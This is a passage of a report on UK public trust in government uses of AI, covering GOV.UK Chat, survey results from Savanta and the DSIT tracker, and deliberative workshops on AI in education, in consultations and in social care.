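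Officials monitor GOV.UK Chat, but users have to check individual answers. The chatbot provides links to the original guidance, with advice on when to consult it, and users in the pilots appreciated being able to do so. But the participants who asked for human review wanted someone in the public service to catch mistakes. People who use a chatbot because the guidance is confusing may struggle to spot an error in the chatbot's summary.

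In August 2026 the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the assistant as experimental. The service is also exploring agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for users as well as answering their questions. Its first pilot helped people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and take a next step, such as applying for a job or training. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* gives March 2027 as the date for "agentic answers", which should make GOV.UK Chat faster and more conversational. The plan covers answers, but the technical design would allow further agentic features later.

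The plan also includes showing the start of an answer before the rest is ready. The developers had warned in March 2026 that this would mean redesigning some of the safety checks. An agent that completes tasks would raise a harder problem. A user can check an answer against the guidance before acting on it, but may not discover a mistake in an application until after the agent has sent it.

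## Trust in government, and what changes it

Trust in AI in public services can mean at least three things. People may trust a model's output to be accurate. They may trust the organisation using the model to act in their interests. Or they may accept a particular use of AI, which is what Thinks Insight & Strategy meant by "comfort".

Someone can have one of these attitudes without the others. A benefits claimant might believe that a fraud detection model is accurate and still distrust the department that runs it. A patient might trust their doctor but doubt the AI summary on the doctor's screen. People may also accept a use of AI without much trust in either the technology or whoever is using it, because they see no point in objecting. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), participants generally felt that opposing AI in government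 would be futile, since no organisation could ignore the gains in speed.

The 2023 focus groups discussed accuracy and particular uses at length, but the study did not measure trust in government. This is a serious gap because people who distrust a department may not believe it when it says its model is accurate or that an official checks every output.

### How far people trust the NHS and the government

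The tracker survey fills part of the gap. The research company Savanta carried out its fourth wave in July and August 2024, interviewing 4,947 adults online and 200 by telephone. The online sample matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, region and social grade. The telephone interviews were for people who rarely go online or find it difficult. They qualified by meeting three of five criteria, such as seldom using email or struggling with smartphones.

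*Public attitudes to data and AI* gives the percentage in each sample who trusted various organisations to act in their best interest:

| Organisation | Online sample | People who rarely go online |
|---|---|---|
| NHS | 85% | 80% |
| Academic researchers | 76% | 42% |
| Banks and other financial institutions | 68% | 63% |
| Researchers at pharmaceutical companies | 68% | 38% |
| The government | 38% | 22% |
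| Social media companies | 33% | 6% |

The question did not mention AI, but the answers show that a hospital and a government department would start with very different levels of public trust if they introduced the same model. The difference is smaller for data. In the online sample, 73% trusted the NHS to use data to improve its services and 46% trusted the government to do so. More people trusted the government to keep their data safe (48%) than to act in their best interest (38%), so some people seem to doubt its motives more than its competence.

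Trust in the government had risen from 31% in August 2023. Labour won a general election in early July 2024, shortly before the interviews began, and the change of government may explain much of the increase. Trust in the government's handling of data also rose on all five of the survey's measures, while the figures for technology companies stayed much the same. If people judge a department's use of data partly by their view of the government as a whole, an election could affect trust more than a new safeguard would.

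Forty percent of the online sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the quality of public services, while 52% expected a positive effect on healthcare. A similar share to the first, 38%, trusted the government, but they may not have been the same people as the 40%.

People who rarely go online trusted every organisation less than the online sample did. Of the 200 interviewed, 22% trusted the government. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about six points either way, which is too small to explain the gap with the online sample. However, people may answer differently when speaking to an interviewer.

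They were also more pessimistic about what AI would do for them. In both samples, 43% expected AI to benefit society. But among those who rarely go online, 51% expected AI to affect them badly and only 17% expected to benefit personally, compared with 39% of the online sample. The telephone sample had only 77 people, so its exact percentages are unreliable, but the worry is understandable. A chatbot that saves time for most people may be no use to someone who struggles with a smartphone, and it could leave fewer staff to answer the phone.

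### Does the organisation matter more than the purpose?

The 2024 survey included another choice experiment, on sharing personal data. Online respondents compared six pairs of scenarios. Each scenario had four features: the organisation that collected the data, the organisation that received it, the purpose and a safeguard. In one possible combination, a job centre would share data with the police to help them measure the quality of their work, and the police would have access only until the project ended. The researchers varied the combinations to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

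The two organisations together accounted for 72% to 73% of the influence on choices, the safeguard for 15% and the purpose for 12%. The results were almost the same whether the scenarios described the data as anonymous or as identifying individuals.

Each option was given a score, where 50% means that it made people neither more nor less likely to choose a scenario. When the data was anonymous, the NHS scored 75.5% as the recipient and big technology companies scored 29.3%. The four purposes all scored between 47% and 53%, and the five safeguards were almost as close together.

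This seems to conflict with the focus groups, where people talked mainly about what a model would do and whether a person would check it. Their order of preference also fits the idea that they were judging organisations. Local authorities scored 57.9% as recipients of anonymous data, schools 52.3% and job centres 43.3%. The NHS scored higher than all three, so the order matches the focus groups' ranking of medical research, town planning, homework marking and the call centre. Assisting doctors is the main exception, since it ranked below town planning despite the public's trust in the NHS. The experiment did not include central government departments, so it offers no comparison for ministerial documents or publicity campaigns. Participants may have said little about trusting the NHS because they took that trust for granted.

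However, the experiment tested data sharing, not AI. Its safeguards covered openness, limits on access and giving the public a say, but not human review. The purposes were also very broad, such as learning more about people living in the UK, because each had to make sense for every organisation. The survey report acknowledges that more specific purposes might have produced a different response. People who read that the NHS wanted to learn more about the population probably imagined a medical reason. If so, some of what the experiment measured as trust in the NHS was the appeal of that medical reason.

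The 2023 choice experiment on AI found that the application mattered most, but it had the opposite weakness, because it did not vary the organisation. People are likely to associate detecting cancer with a hospital and assessing a loan with a bank, so some of the application's influence may have come from trust in the NHS or distrust of lenders. In both experiments, the feature with the most varied options had the most influence. To separate the effects of application and organisation, researchers would need to vary both, for example by asking about the same cancer scan in an NHS hospital and at a technology company.

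The 2023 experiment more directly supports the focus groups' demand for human accountability. Half the respondents saw each risk with a promise to deal with it. According to *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the most popular of the six pairings included a promise that a human would always be responsible for decisions. It scored 56.8%, compared with 50.8% when people saw only the risk that it would be hard to know who was responsible. The promise did not mention checking the output, so the result is weak evidence about human review.

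Neither experiment let people reject both scenarios, so the results show which arrangements people preferred but not how many they would accept. Both experiments also took place entirely online and did not include the people who trusted government least.

### Do information and discussion change people's views?

Surveys record what people think given what they already know. Deliberative research first gives people information and time to discuss it, which can show whether their views change as they learn more.

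DSIT's *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024) describes workshops with 72 parents and 36 pupils from Birmingham, Bristol and Newcastle. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and the Department for Education commissioned the workshops, and Thinks Insight & Strategy ran them in February and March 2024. Half the parents attended six-hour workshops with their children, and the others attended two two-hour online sessions a week apart. The parents were evenly split between those excited about AI and those sceptical or worried about it.

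Most participants were sceptical at first, and many imagined machines replacing teachers. By the end they were largely comfortable with teachers using AI to plan lessons or mark classwork, but not exams. Pupils had worried that a model would pass their work on to others, but some felt better after hearing that their work would be one piece among millions used to improve the model.

Information also created new doubts. As participants learned how models are trained, more of them questioned the quality of the data, and an animation about bias left some worried that AI would reinforce it. DSIT reported that trust rose and fell during the sessions, but did not publish figures for trust at the start and end.

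Participants' trust also depended on who would control pupils' data. They trusted schools most and technology companies hardly at all. They wanted the Department for Education to set rules but were nervous about what other departments might do with the data. Parents of children with special educational needs feared the data could affect their children's entitlement to benefits. In the 2024 tracker survey, 73% of the online sample thought departments shared data about specific individuals at least sometimes.

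The Department for Transport's workshops took place in the summer of 2023, soon after the original focus groups. Thinks Insight & Strategy brought together 71 people in London, Newport and Glasgow for three hours each. Participants watched a demonstration of ChatGPT and considered two proposed uses of AI, analysing responses to public consultations and drafting replies to letters and emails. They recorded their views on worksheets at the beginning and end.

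Participants were more comfortable with AI analysing consultations, which they expected computers to do well, than with AI writing letters, which they thought required empathy. The department then described its safeguards, including checks by a person. Most finished the session comfortable with the consultation tool, but opinion on letters remained divided. Some doubted that officials would check the drafts properly. The department did not publish the worksheet results, so we know the direction of the change but not its size.

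The workshops also tested ways of telling people that AI had been used. Participants preferred a label saying that AI had helped to draft a letter and that a human had fully checked it. A few thought any label might make people trust even a correct reply less. People may therefore want government to be open about using AI, but this openness may not always make them more confident in the result.

The researchers separately interviewed nine people from organisations that regularly deal with the department, and some of them distrusted the process more than the technology. They thought consultation results came out late because ministers disliked the findings, not because officials needed longer to analyse them, and a more accurate model would not solve that problem.

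The *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), from the research and innovation foundation Nesta, covers Consult, a government tool that finds themes in responses to public consultations, much like the one the transport workshops had discussed. The proportion of the study's 144 participants who trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% by the end, a net gain of about 16 people. The figures do not show whether the increase lasted, and some people may have answered more favourably after spending several hours with the organisers.

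Forty-five percent thought Consult's benefits outweighed its risks and 29% thought the opposite. More than three-quarters remained concerned that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent this. Many groups were also uncomfortable about relying on a model from an American company, so trust in the organisation using a tool may depend partly on its suppliers.

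Nesta's participants were much more positive about Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta held 18 workshops of about three and a half hours with 137 people, and 74% concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Only 13% were satisfied with the current social care process, which probably made them more willing to try something new. The large difference between the results for the two tools suggests that people in these workshops do not strongly approve of whatever tool the organisers present.

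### Who chooses the information

Organisers still decide which tool people discuss and what they hear about it. Tennison (2024), in *What do public attitudes to AI in education teach us about technology*, criticised the education study on these grounds. Its participants watched videos of six speakers and could not question them. The speakers were:

- a manager from Faculty, an AI company that was developing education tools for the government
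- a data scientist from 10 Downing Street
- two specialists in digital education, who described the benefits of AI
- an official from the Department for Education, who covered risks to privacy, data protection and intellectual property
- an education minister, who discussed wider benefits and risks

Participants heard from no ordinary teachers, teaching unions or groups that campaign for children's digital rights. Tennison also suspected that facilitators had challenged people's concerns to change their minds, although she allowed that the report's wording might have given her that impression. Her own organisation, Connected by Data, had worked on a public panel where learning about AI also made people more positive, at least initially. She did not object to giving people information, but she argued that outsiders will accept such results only if they believe the evidence was balanced.

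The transport study took some care over this by asking two experts to review its materials. But one of them worked for the CDEI, which was part of government, so calling both reviewers independent overstated their independence.

The choice of question can also shape the result. The education researchers asked when AI would be acceptable in schools, but not whether parents would rather the money went to something else. When the government later announced £4 million for educational AI, it said in its press release that the research showed parents wanted teachers to use generative AI. As Tennison pointed out, the parents had only said which uses they would be most comfortable with.

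Even in a perfectly balanced workshop, participants stop being typical of the public once they have spent hours learning about a tool. Most people whose social worker uses Magic Notes will get a brief explanation at best, and their reactions may be closer to the participants' reactions at the start of the day.

The organisers do not claim that participants can settle policy. DSIT said that the suggestions from the education study needed further research and consultation before anyone acted on them. Nesta says its results should be considered alongside technical evaluations, and it uses the discussions to advise developers and public bodies on how to address people's concerns. Informed opinions are more useful for that purpose than first reactions, because a council can act on a request for a clear consent procedure or better training for social workers but can do little about a general dislike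 of AI.

Nesta also promotes the process as a way to build public trust, which makes it harder to treat it as a neutral test of whether a tool deserves that trust. A body that wants to introduce a tool has a reason to prefer workshops that make people more confident in the tool. Publishing the materials and inviting critics to speak would make the results more credible.

Nesta's national polling shows that the wider public can start with different views from the workshop participants. In an Opinium survey of 2,050 UK adults, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, 41% said AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector, and 29% wanted it widely adopted. Only 29% supported using AI in social care, compared with the 74% of workshop participants who thought the benefits of Magic Notes outweighed its risks.

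The poll asked about AI in social care generally, while the workshops considered one particular tool, so the 45-point difference does not measure the effect of deliberation. People asked the general question may imagine a computer deciding who gets care, and may be relieved to learn that the tool takes notes. A survey could test this cheaply by giving a national sample a two-sentence description of Magic Notes before asking whether its benefits outweigh its risks. If most people approved, much of the difference would come from knowing what the tool does, and public bodies could gain considerable support just by describing their tools clearly.
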